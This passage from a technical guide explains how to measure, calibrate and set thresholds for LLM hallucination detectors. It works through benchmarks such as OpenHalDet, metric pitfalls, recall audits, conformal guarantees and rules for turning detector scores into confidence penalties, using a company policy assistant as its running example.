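A company that switches to a better language model may therefore find that its detector seems to get worse. If the base rate falls from 10% to 2%, six out of seven flags will be false alarms, and reviewers may stop taking them seriously. (The real change could be larger, because the errors that remain may also be harder to detect.)

AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are hallucinated and how many are not. If the number of hallucinated answers tripled and the detector scored them the same way, precision would rise and AUROC would stay the same. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms a company's staff will have to read.

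### Choosing a measure

Accuracy, the share of answers that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure when hallucinations are uncommon. The policy assistant's detector scores 89%, slightly less than a detector that never flags anything would.

| Measure | What it answers | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Do hallucinated answers tend to score higher than sound ones? | The company can only afford a low false-alarm rate |
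| Precision-recall curve | How many flags are right at each level of recall? | The test set has a different base rate from live use |
| F1 | How good are precision and recall together, at one threshold? | Most of the test answers are hallucinated |
| Balanced accuracy | How often is the detector right, if both kinds of answer count equally? | One kind of answer is much rarer than the other |

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no company would use. For example, two detectors tested on the policy assistant's answers could both have an AUROC of 0.80. Detector A ranks 60 of the 100 hallucinations above every sound answer and scores the other 40 at random. Detector B ranks every hallucination above the safest 60% of sound answers but can't distinguish hallucinations from the riskiest 40%. If the company will tolerate 90 false alarms, A catches 64 hallucinations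 and B catches only 25. If it will tolerate 360, A catches 76 and B catches all 100.

A precision-recall curve shows these trade-offs more directly. Researchers often reduce it to the area under the curve, but a detector that guesses gets an area roughly equal to the share of test answers in the class it is looking for. Comparing areas across different sets of answers can therefore favor a score that is no better than guessing. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, one score had an AUROC of 0.50 on sentences from GPT-4o's long answers, which is no better than guessing, but its precision-recall area was 0.60. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, a score that did better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59, had a slightly lower precision-recall area of 0.59.

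F1 has a similar problem. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision equal to the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on four small models' answers to three question sets, with hallucination rates of 2.5%, 74% and 93%. Thresholds chosen on either of the two sets with high rates gave the following average F1 scores.

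| Test questions | Hallucinated | Average F1 in HalluScan | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 2.5% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Natural Questions, real searches | 74% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 93% | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The scores of 0.82 and 0.85 look good, but flagging every answer would have done better.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, because flagging everything scores only 0.50. But it weights the error rates on hallucinated and sound answers equally, so for the policy assistant one missed hallucination counts as much as nine false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raised recall from 80% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%. Balanced accuracy would rise from 0.85 to 0.875, while precision would fall from 47% to 35%. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed hallucination does compared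 with a false alarm.

The most practical figure is usually recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which the company should choose based on how many answers its staff can review. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), the detector caught 66% of hallucinations on TriviaQA, 69% on HotpotQA and 88% on PopQA while flagging at most 30% of sound answers. For the policy assistant, a 30% false-alarm rate would mean 270 false alarms, and with 69% recall, precision would be only 20%.

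#### Scoring highlighted text

A detector that highlights the unsupported words needs a different measure, because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) studied 154 model outputs that several people had marked up. They treated one person's highlights as a detector's output and scored them against the text that most of the others had marked. The average F1 was 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters. A detector can't reasonably be expected to beat human annotators by much, so a low exact-match score may be weak evidence of poor quality.

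Belikova and Rykov propose a more forgiving measure, which counts a highlight as correct if it is entirely inside the marked text. A detector can therefore get a full score by highlighting one character of each error, so a builder should report this measure alongside character overlap.

### Small test sets

The uncertainty in an AUROC depends mostly on the number of answers of the rarer kind. *Grounding Probes* tested a probe combined with another detector on 450 GPT-4 answers, of which 9.3% were hallucinated, close to the policy assistant's rate. The AUROC was 0.87, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.81 to 0.93 because there were only about 42 hallucinations.

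With fewer examples, even the ranking of detectors is unreliable. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested four detectors on 200 trivia questions. A simple word-overlap score came first for Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.84, while semantic entropy came first for Qwen2.5-3B, at 0.89. But the two models answered only 12 and 5 questions correctly, and some confidence intervals were as wide as 0.36, so the difference in which detector came first could easily be due to chance.

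Even a narrow interval can be unreliable when the test includes few hallucinations. Cherif reports an AUROC of 0.93 for agreement among samples on the science questions, with an interval of 0.88 to 0.98, but only five of the 200 answers were hallucinations. Cherif calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which redraws the test answers at random many times and recalculates the AUROC each time. Every redraw uses the same five hallucinations, so the interval can't show how the detector would do on different ones.

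Hussain and Kantarcioglu apply three checks to any AUROC above 0.85:

- The lower end of the bootstrap interval should be at least 0.80.
- The score should fall to about 0.50 when they shuffle the labels.
- The detector should beat a simple comparison of the texts by at least 0.05.

The last check is the most useful for finding benchmarks where a detector can tell false answers from true ones by wording alone. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this problem, because it also breaks the link between wording and label.

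### OpenHalDet

OpenHalDet, which Li and colleagues published in June 2026, is one of the broadest comparisons of detectors. It covers 17 datasets and 16 detection methods, one of them in two versions. The main tests use the open models Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Every detector scores the same answers and is tested against the same labels, which removes many of the differences that make separate papers hard to compare.

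The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much AUROC depends on the task. SelfCheckGPT here is the version that uses an entailment model, and the last column gives the best result from any detector.

| Task | Stated confidence | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA probe | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
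| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics (2 datasets) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Code (2 datasets) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Tool use | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

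No family of methods was best throughout. On Llama-3.2-3B, methods that use token probabilities averaged 0.665, those that use only text averaged 0.661, and those that use internal activations averaged 0.659. The differences within a family were much larger. On the same model, the activation-based methods MIND and CCS averaged 0.75 and 0.57, respectively.

Scores also varied by model. PRISM, another probe, was the best detector for answers based on retrieved documents with Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.80, but it scored only 0.60 with Qwen3-8B. A company therefore can't assume that the top detector in a table will also be the best for its own model.

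Li and colleagues trained the strongest probes on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another 20%. This also gave the probes an advantage over most of the other detectors, which had not been trained on labelled examples of the same task. Probes often fail on unfamiliar tasks, so these results apply to a company that can label several hundred or more of its own answers.

#### Reading the scores

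A detector's published score also depends on how the researchers implemented it. Semantic entropy did much worse in OpenHalDet than in its original tests, where it averaged 0.79. OpenHalDet used five samples instead of ten, used a different entailment model, and weighted the samples by their total probability. That weighting can let one sample dominate when answers are long, which may partly explain the near-random results on mathematics.

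*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.94 for SAPLMA on three datasets, while SAPLMA's overall averages in OpenHalDet were 0.73 to 0.78. The higher figures come from the layer that worked best for each model and dataset, whereas OpenHalDet used the final layer by default. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, and that scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if the answers, labels and scoring methods are similar enough.

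OpenHalDet's lowest scores are probably a little too high. Li and colleagues used the test set to decide whether a higher score should mean more risk or less, and no AUROC in their results is below 0.50. This raises the scores of weak detectors, especially on small test sets. HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, had 33 test answers, and the published scores are consistent with a split of 10 and 23 between the two labels. With that split, a detector that guessed at random would average about 0.59 if the researchers reversed every score below 0.50. In live use, a company has to choose the direction before it knows which answers are wrong.

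The benchmark has other limits. All its labels come from one judge model, GPT-4o mini, so they include that model's mistakes. It excludes abstentions, so it can't test whether a detector wrongly flags an answer such as "I can't find this in the policies". Its main models are small. When Li and colleagues also ran Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets, some methods did noticeably worse. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT fell from 0.92 with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.72, and perplexity from 0.91 to 0.79, while SAPLMA fell only from 0.92 to 0.87. This pattern would be expected if larger models repeat more of their mistakes, but two models are too few to establish that.

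#### Cost

Li and colleagues also measured the time needed to process up to 100 answers, including the time to generate any extra text the detector needs from the model. They call this Cost@100. The figures below are averages over four datasets, with Llama-3.2-3B running on one H800 processor.

| Detector | Cost@100 (seconds) | Extra generation per answer | AUROC in the cost test |
|---|---|---|---|
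| Perplexity | 4.5 | None | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA probe | 4.6 | None | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 | One short reply | 0.58 |
| Self-evaluation | 174 | One longer reply | 0.75 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 441 | Five answers | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 444 | Five answers | 0.64 |

SelfCheckGPT took almost 100 times as long as perplexity and was no more accurate in this test. At these speeds, 1,000 answers would take about 74 minutes with SelfCheckGPT and 45 seconds with perplexity. The accuracy figures are rough because the timing test used only about 20 test answers per dataset. SAPLMA's low score is probably also due to its small training set in this test, since it averaged 0.72 on the same four datasets in the full benchmark.

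Some of the timings are easy to misread. SAR, another sampling method, is listed at only 5.1 seconds even though it uses five extra answers, so that figure probably leaves out the time needed to generate them. A probe that predicts semantic entropy has the longest listed time, 453 seconds, but it needs the samples only for training and then scores an answer in under a millisecond.

A probe that reads another model's answers can also use fairly little compute. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tried seven open models as readers, the largest 18 times the size of the smallest. The models' results differed by only 2.3 percentage points, so a company using this method could start with the smallest.

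For the policy assistant, reviewers' time is likely to cost more than computing. If a reviewer needs three minutes per flagged answer, the 170 flags take eight and a half hours to review, including four and a half hours spent on false alarms. A slower detector that raised fewer false alarms could easily save more in review costs than it added in computing costs.

### Tests on stronger models

Detailed tests of detectors are much rarer on frontier models than on small open models. The results below come from models that their developers have since replaced.

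Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, used 14 language models as judges. They planted errors in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions, for example by changing a date or a nationality, and mixed these with an equal number of unaltered texts. Each judge labelled each text "hallucinated", "not hallucinated" or "uncertain", and "uncertain" earned half a mark. The table gives results for the English texts. The last column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out the uncertain answers.

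| Judge | Published accuracy | Answered "uncertain" | Accuracy when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 1% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 9% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 16% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 56% | 84% |

GPT-5 Mini has the lowest published accuracy of the five models because it gave a verdict less than half the time. When it did give one, it was more reliable than GPT-5.4. The half marks for uncertain answers are even more confusing in a second test, in which every text described something that doesn't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro never accepted an English text as sound, but its published recall on those texts is only 53% because it called 7% of them hallucinated and was uncertain about the other 93%.

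Even the best of these judges would raise many false alarms at a realistic base rate. A judge that correctly classified 92% of sound answers and 92% of hallucinated ones would have a precision of 56% on the policy assistant's answers.

The judges did worse on records of AI agents using tools, where the best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. Those results may not carry over to real errors. Qiu and colleagues also tested the 14 models on naturally occurring hallucinations, and the correlation between the models' accuracy on planted and natural errors was 0.95 for English texts but only 0.17 for agent records.

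Frontier models vary in how well their stated confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured this for 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions. The AUROC was 0.79 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.65 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's confidence ratings worked well on applied subjects (0.82) but were close to chance on its weakest group of subjects (0.54).

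Errors are even harder to detect in long answers. When *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers sentence by sentence, various methods based on sampling and stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.57. None of these studies tested anything like a policy assistant that answers from documents, so a company using a current frontier model will have to run its own test.

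### Estimating recall in live use

After launch, staff usually review only the flagged answers. They can then measure the detector's precision but not its recall, because they don't know how many hallucinations it missed. User complaints reveal only some of them, since users often can't tell that an answer is wrong.

The company can estimate recall by also reviewing a random sample of the passed answers. Suppose staff check all 170 flagged answers and find 80 hallucinations. They then pick 83 of the 830 passed answers at random and find 2 more. They checked a tenth of the passed answers, so the estimate is 20 missed hallucinations in all:

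estimated recall = 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two errors. The exact 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 83 runs from about 0.3% to 8.4%. Across all 830 passed answers, that is between 2 and 70 missed hallucinations, so recall could be anywhere from about 53% to 97%. Even if the reviewers had found no errors in the sample, there could still be up to about 29 among the passed answers (the one-sided 95% limit), and recall could be as low as 73%.

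Pooling several audits narrows the interval. If the company repeats this for ten batches of 1,000 answers and finds, in total, 800 hallucinations among the flagged answers and 20 in the samples, the estimated recall is still 80%, but the interval is now about 72% to 87%. Pooling works only if the model, the detector and the threshold stay the same throughout.

Reviewers can also check more of the answers that nearly reached the threshold, where missed hallucinations are likely to be more common. They then have to scale up each group separately. Suppose 130 passed answers scored just below the threshold and 700 scored well below it. Staff review 50 from each group and find 5 hallucinations in the first and 1 in the second:

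estimated missed = 5 × (130/50) + 1 × (700/50) = 13 + 14 = 27

Treating the 100 reviewed answers as one random sample would give 50, almost twice as many. The low-scoring group still needs a reasonable sample, because it contains the errors the detector missed.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more in this audit than in most. Of the 830 passed answers, 20 are actually hallucinated. If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of the sound ones as hallucinated, they will add about 16 to the estimate, nearly doubling it. A second person should therefore check every error found in the sample, which takes little time when there are few. Mixing flagged and passed answers and hiding the scores also helps keep reviewers from going easier on answers the detector passed.

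## Converting a raw score into a probability or a guaranteed error rate

The detector gave the policy assistant's answer about annual leave a score of 0.82, but only 60% of earlier answers with similar scores were hallucinated. Such gaps are common because most detectors measure something other than the probability of a hallucination. For example, a score of 0.7 may mean that an entailment model gave the weakest claim a 30% chance of support, or that 70% of repeated samples disagreed with the answer. In either case, the share of such answers that are hallucinated could be higher or lower than 70%.

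Raw scores can also be far too low. In HalluScan, Cherif scored answers from small models by how much five samples disagreed. Most scores fell between 0.05 and 0.20, yet the hallucination rates at those scores were 39% to 69%.

A penalty built on raw scores therefore has no fixed meaning. Suppose the company multiplies a confidence of 0.90 by 1 − h. A raw score of 0.15 gives 0.77, which passes the assistant's threshold of 0.70. If half of the answers with that score are hallucinated, the result should have been 0.45. Switching to a detector that spreads its scores differently would also change every penalty, even for the same answers.

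In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) calibrate the scores before using them to flag hallucinations. When they skipped this step, results got worse on most of their datasets and measures.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Both methods learn the conversion from answers that people have labelled as hallucinated or sound. The builder should not reuse the answers that trained the detector, because its scores will look better on those than on new answers.

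Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives the formula, written here with h as the raw score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(A·h + B))

The builder lists the score and label of each answer, and a program finds the values of A and B that make the labels most probable. A is negative if risk rises with h. The builder then fixes both values and applies the formula to each new score. With A = −5 and B = 3.7, a score of 0.82 becomes a probability of 0.60, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.45, and a score of 0.04 becomes 0.03.

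Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of hallucination never falls as the score rises. The program sorts the answers by score and uses each label as the starting estimate, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for sound. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the program merges the two and assigns their average to both. It repeats this until the estimates never fall. With ten answers, the result might look like this.

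| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hallucinated answer at 0.20 comes before two sound ones, so the program merges all three into a block with a probability of one third. It also gives every answer scoring 0.75 or higher a probability of 1, based on only three answers. Pesaranghader and Li recommend isotonic regression when the raw scores are badly wrong in a way no S-shaped curve would fit, but its flexibility makes it easier to overfit a small sample.

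In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on mathematics questions with five open models. Isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 labelled examples, although the number needed depended on how difficult the questions were. The policy assistant would need more, because 50 random answers would include only about five hallucinations.

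The labelled answers should have the same mix of hallucinated and sound answers as live use. If staff label every flagged answer but only a tenth of the passed ones, the program has to count each labelled passed answer ten times. Otherwise it will overestimate the risk.

Both methods keep the answers in the same order, apart from ties that isotonic regression creates, so AUROC hardly changes and the detector gets no better at telling good answers from bad. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, points out that changing the order requires another source of information.

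### Measuring calibration

The two usual measures are expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, and lower is better for both. To compute ECE, the builder groups answers with similar scores, finds the gap between each group's average score and its observed hallucination rate, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the predicted probability of hallucination and y is 1 if the answer is hallucinated and 0 if it is sound.

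Suppose a detector gives 100 answers one of three scores.

| Score | Answers | Hallucinated | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

ECE = 0.50 × 0.08 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.19

For the Brier score, each of the 49 sound answers in the first row adds (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01, and the hallucinated one adds (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. The row's total is 1.3. The other rows add 7.2 and 3.4:

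Brier score = (1.3 + 7.2 + 3.4) / 100 = 0.119

If the company replaces the three scores with the observed rates, ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.071. A fair test would use new answers, since the company chose these probabilities to match the old ones. The Brier score stays above 0 because each row still mixes hallucinated and sound answers. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Brier score is always the sum of two parts, (1) the average squared gap between the score and the observed rate and (2) the variation that the scores leave unexplained. For the original scores, these parts are 0.048 and 0.071.

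A low ECE alone can be misleading. A detector that gave every answer a 10% chance of being hallucinated would have an ECE of 0 on this table, but it couldn't distinguish hallucinated answers from the others. Its Brier score would be 0.090, worse than the 0.071 of the converted scores.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found a similar problem in practice. Platt scaling often reduced a version of ECE from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but Brier scores stayed high. A nearly flat curve, which gives almost every item the average rate, would produce this pattern.

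#### Calibration in HalluScan

Cherif's results also show that a detector can be well calibrated and still rank answers badly. Semantic entropy had the lowest ECE of the six methods, 0.083, but its AUROC was only 0.53. Self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own claims, had the highest AUROC, 0.69, but an ECE of 0.39. Semantic entropy's figures somewhat overstate its performance, because Cherif reversed its scores after finding that they ran opposite to the expected direction.

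Cherif also sorted all 600 answers by agreement among samples and divided them into eighths. The hallucination rate was 73% in the least confident eighth and still 36% in the most confident eighth, where the average confidence of 0.93 would imply about 7%. The rate did not fall steadily between the two.

Subject matter explained much of this, because the hallucination rate ranged from 2.5% on the school science questions to 93% on those about common misconceptions. Using the average rate for each of the three question sets as the prediction for every question in that set would have given a Brier score of about 0.09, compared with 0.25 for predicting the overall rate of 57% every time. Agreement among samples reflected the subject only indirectly, so a confident answer to a misconception question was still likely to be wrong.

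### Calibration within groups

Suppose the policy assistant's detector assigns a 10% probability of hallucination to each of 200 answers, half about leave and half about travel. If 2 of the leave answers and 18 of the travel answers are hallucinated, the overall rate is 10%. The detector is calibrated on average, but its estimate is too high for leave and too low for travel. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a model that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies citations for mathematical theorems. Its confidence could be too low for the capitals and too high for the citations, yet correct on average.

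One solution is to fit a separate curve for each subject, but groups often overlap. An answer about travel may also contain a number, and both features may affect its risk of error. Multicalibration aims for calibration within every chosen group at once, even when the groups overlap.

The company first defines the groups, for example by clustering similar questions or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one. The program then rounds the probabilities to a fixed set of levels and compares the predicted and observed rates for every combination of group and level. It picks the combination with the largest value of

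share of all answers × (predicted rate − observed rate)²

and moves its probabilities to the observed rate. This can disturb the calibration of an overlapping group, so the program checks every combination again and repeats the process until all the errors are small. Apart from rounding, each correction lowers the Brier score on the labelled data by the value of the expression above.

Some combinations contain very few answers, which makes overfitting likely. Detommaso and colleagues tested the basic algorithm on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and averaged the results over four models. The Brier score fell from 0.305 to 0.252, but a single curve similar to Platt scaling did better, at 0.228. Their improved version corrects wider ranges of scores and stops when the Brier score on separate data no longer falls. It reached 0.225.

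The improved version also had smaller calibration errors than the single curve in all 16 subject areas, though the difference was usually small. On law questions, for example, the average squared error was 0.126 before calibration, 0.0096 with the single curve and 0.0085 with multicalibration. A company should therefore try a single curve first and add groups only if an audit finds large differences between subjects.

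The choice of groups also matters. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examined computer security answers with a confidence between 70% and 80% after calibration by topic. Average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%, so the scores seemed well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 91% for the rest.

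Adding groups based on the written reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four sets of questions, compared with topic groups alone. The method relies on features of the reasoning being related to errors, so it can work even if the reasoning doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. It requires access to the reasoning and a second model to label it. The hallucination tests used only one generating model, Qwen3-8B.

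More groups also need more labels. Valentin and colleagues used 80% of each dataset for multicalibration, which meant roughly 7,000 to 14,000 labelled examples.

### Recalibrating after a change

A conversion is reliable only for answers like the ones used to fit it. Ma and colleagues found that conversions often transferred unevenly between datasets and models. For example, a conversion fitted on one dataset might work on a second, while one fitted on the second might not work on the first. The company should therefore fit a new conversion whenever it changes the language model or the detector, or adds a new subject.

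If only the base rate changes, the company can correct the old probabilities without fitting a new curve:

new odds = old odds × (odds at new base rate / odds at old base rate)

Suppose the conversion gives an answer a 60% chance of being hallucinated when the base rate is 10%. If the base rate falls to 2%, the odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × (1/49) / (1/9), or about 0.28, which is a probability of 22%. Without the correction, the company would penalize the answer far too heavily. The formula assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same among hallucinated answers and among sound ones. A new model may break this assumption by making subtler mistakes.

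Regular audits can show when the conversion is out of date. If the converted probabilities for 1,000 answers add up to 100, there should be about 100 hallucinations among them. An audit that finds many more or fewer suggests something has changed. The company should also run this check separately for each subject, since errors in different subjects can cancel out in the total.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

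Sometimes a company wants to limit how many hallucinations get through and doesn't need a probability. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning scores into decisions with known error rates, can set a threshold that does this. It uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be calibrated.

Suppose the company has 200 answers that people have confirmed as hallucinated, and it will accept a miss rate of 10%. It sorts the scores of these answers from lowest to highest and flags every new answer whose score is at least the 20th-lowest score.

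This works because a new hallucinated answer, if it resembles the old ones, is equally likely to land in any of the 201 positions around the 200 sorted scores. The detector misses it only if it lands in one of the 20 positions below the threshold, a chance of 20/201, or 9.95%. In general, with n known hallucinations and a permitted miss rate α, the company uses the kth lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The formula in *The Semantic Illusion* rounds up instead, which would give the 21st lowest score and a miss rate of up to 10.4%, slightly over the limit.

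The 10% limit applies on average over all the sets of 200 hallucinations the company might have collected. With any one set, the true miss rate will usually be between about 6% and 14%. A larger set narrows this range.

Collecting the set is the hard part. At a base rate of 10%, the company would have to label about 2,000 random answers to find 200 hallucinations. Using hallucinations that the detector has already flagged would be quicker, but those have high scores by definition, so the threshold would be too high and the guarantee would not hold.

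The method also assumes that new hallucinations are like the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the cases arrive carries no information. A new language model or a new kind of question might break the guarantee, but a change in the base rate alone doesn't, because the threshold depends only on hallucinated answers.

#### The cost in false alarms

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. *The Semantic Illusion* measured false alarms for a detector that averages three scores: the distance between the embeddings of the answer and its source, an entailment score, and the share of words with no close match in the source. The paper set thresholds to catch about 95% of hallucinations.

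| Test answers | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth, answers by several models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval, errors by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The detector caught about as many hallucinations as intended in every test. But on HaluEval it also flagged every sound answer, which makes the guarantee useless. Accepting a 20% miss rate lowered false alarms on HaluEval only to 90%. If the detector had the same false-alarm rate on the policy assistant's answers as on RAGTruth, the company would have to review about 790 of its 900 sound answers.

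The swapped answers were easy to detect because they had little to do with the source. They scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.11 for sound answers. On HaluEval, false answers averaged 0.33 and sound answers 0.30. A false answer that changes one detail of a policy will be almost as similar to the policy as a correct answer.

The paper also tested GPT-4o mini as a judge on HaluEval. It flagged only 7% of the sound answers but caught just 67% of the hallucinations, well short of the 95% target. At the same catch rate, the embedding method would flag an estimated 78% of sound answers. The judge was clearly better, but the paper doesn't show how many sound answers it would flag if it had to catch 95% of hallucinations. The results don't rule out all low-compute detectors, since other researchers have done well on HaluEval with classifiers trained on labelled examples.

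#### Conformal abstention

A company can also use the method to choose how often the model answers, then estimate how often those answers will be correct. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, sorting a labelled set of right and wrong answers by uncertainty. To have the model answer half of all questions, the company sets the threshold near the middle score, and the model abstains on anything more uncertain.

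The second step finds a lower bound on accuracy:

accuracy when answering ≥ (share of correct answers kept × overall accuracy) / share of questions answered

Suppose 600 of 1,000 labelled answers are correct, and 450 of those 600 fall on the confident side of the threshold. The bound is 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.50, or 90%. The exact formula makes small corrections for sample size. The bound is approximate because the proof treats accuracy in the labelled set as the model's true accuracy. The approximation matters little with thousands of labels but could matter with a hundred.

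Xu and colleagues tested the method on six sets of questions, mainly with Gemma-3-4B. Their own uncertainty score, which measures how much the model's stored knowledge changes its internal activations, gave the best results, with an average accuracy of 75% on the questions the model answered. A company can use the method to predict accuracy, but the accuracy itself depends on how well the uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones.

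### When calibrated scores overlap

A system may have to give up many correct answers even when its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows this with a simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. The researchers drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, designed to resemble those of real models, and then applied isotonic regression. The resulting scores were almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71.

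The simulated model had to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, including those on which it abstained. Of 1,000 questions, it would answer 360 correctly and 50 incorrectly, and abstain on 590, so about 12% of the answers it gave would be wrong. The same distributions imply that the model would have to discard about 97% of its correct answers for only 5% of the answers it gave to be wrong.

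Calibration can't solve this because the problem is in the ranking. If 60% of the answers at some score are correct, the system can only show all of them or none, because an accurate label of 60% doesn't identify which ones are wrong. Yona and colleagues found that raising the AUROC reduces the number of correct answers withheld, but slowly. At 0.85, near the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, reaching the 5% target would still mean withholding about 28% of the correct answers. That share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

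The exact percentages depend on the shapes of the simulated distributions as well as the AUROC. The simulation represents models that answer from memory, whereas a policy assistant can check its answers against documents. That check may separate good answers from bad more sharply than the model's own confidence does.

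## Combining the hallucination score with other signals as a penalty

A confidence system can use a detector's result to lower its estimate in several ways, and these can produce very different estimates for the same answer.

Suppose the policy assistant's other signals put the confidence in an answer at 0.90, and the detector then flags the answer. The detector flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 10% of sound ones, so a flag is 8 times as likely on a hallucinated answer as on a sound one. In the formulas below, c is the confidence before the detector's result, c′ is the confidence after it, and p is the calibrated probability of hallucination given that result alone, which is 0.47 in this example.

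| Rule | Formula | c′ after the flag | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | c′ = c − w × p | 0.71 if w = 0.4 | A flag costs the same number of points at any starting confidence |
| Multiplication | c′ = c × (1 − p) | 0.48 | c and p describe separate, independent ways to fail |
| Updating the odds | new odds = old odds / 8 | 0.53 | Among hallucinated answers, and among sound ones, the flag is unrelated to the other signals |
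| Cap | c′ = the lower of c and 0.30 | 0.30 | No other evidence can outweigh the flag |
| Fitted model | Learned from labelled answers | Depends on the data | New answers resemble the labelled ones |

A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is right. Dividing the odds by 8 gives 1.125 to 1, or a probability of 0.53. This probability is correct if the assumption in the table holds.

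Multiplication gives a lower figure because it counts the base rate twice. The 0.47 and the 0.90 both already take into account that 10% of the assistant's answers are hallucinated. The difference is small here but grows when the other evidence is strong. If c were 0.98, updating the odds would give 0.86 and multiplication only 0.52. Multiplication can never give a flagged answer a confidence above 0.53, however strong the other evidence is.

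Multiplication also penalizes answers that the detector passes. Since 2.4% of those are hallucinated, a pass would lower the confidence from 0.90 to 0.88, when it ought to raise it. Updating the odds avoids this problem. The detector passes 90% of sound answers and 20% of hallucinated ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 4.5, from 9 to 40.5, which raises the confidence to 0.98.

Multiplication is the right rule when an answer has to meet two separate requirements, such as that it agrees with a policy document and that the document is up to date.

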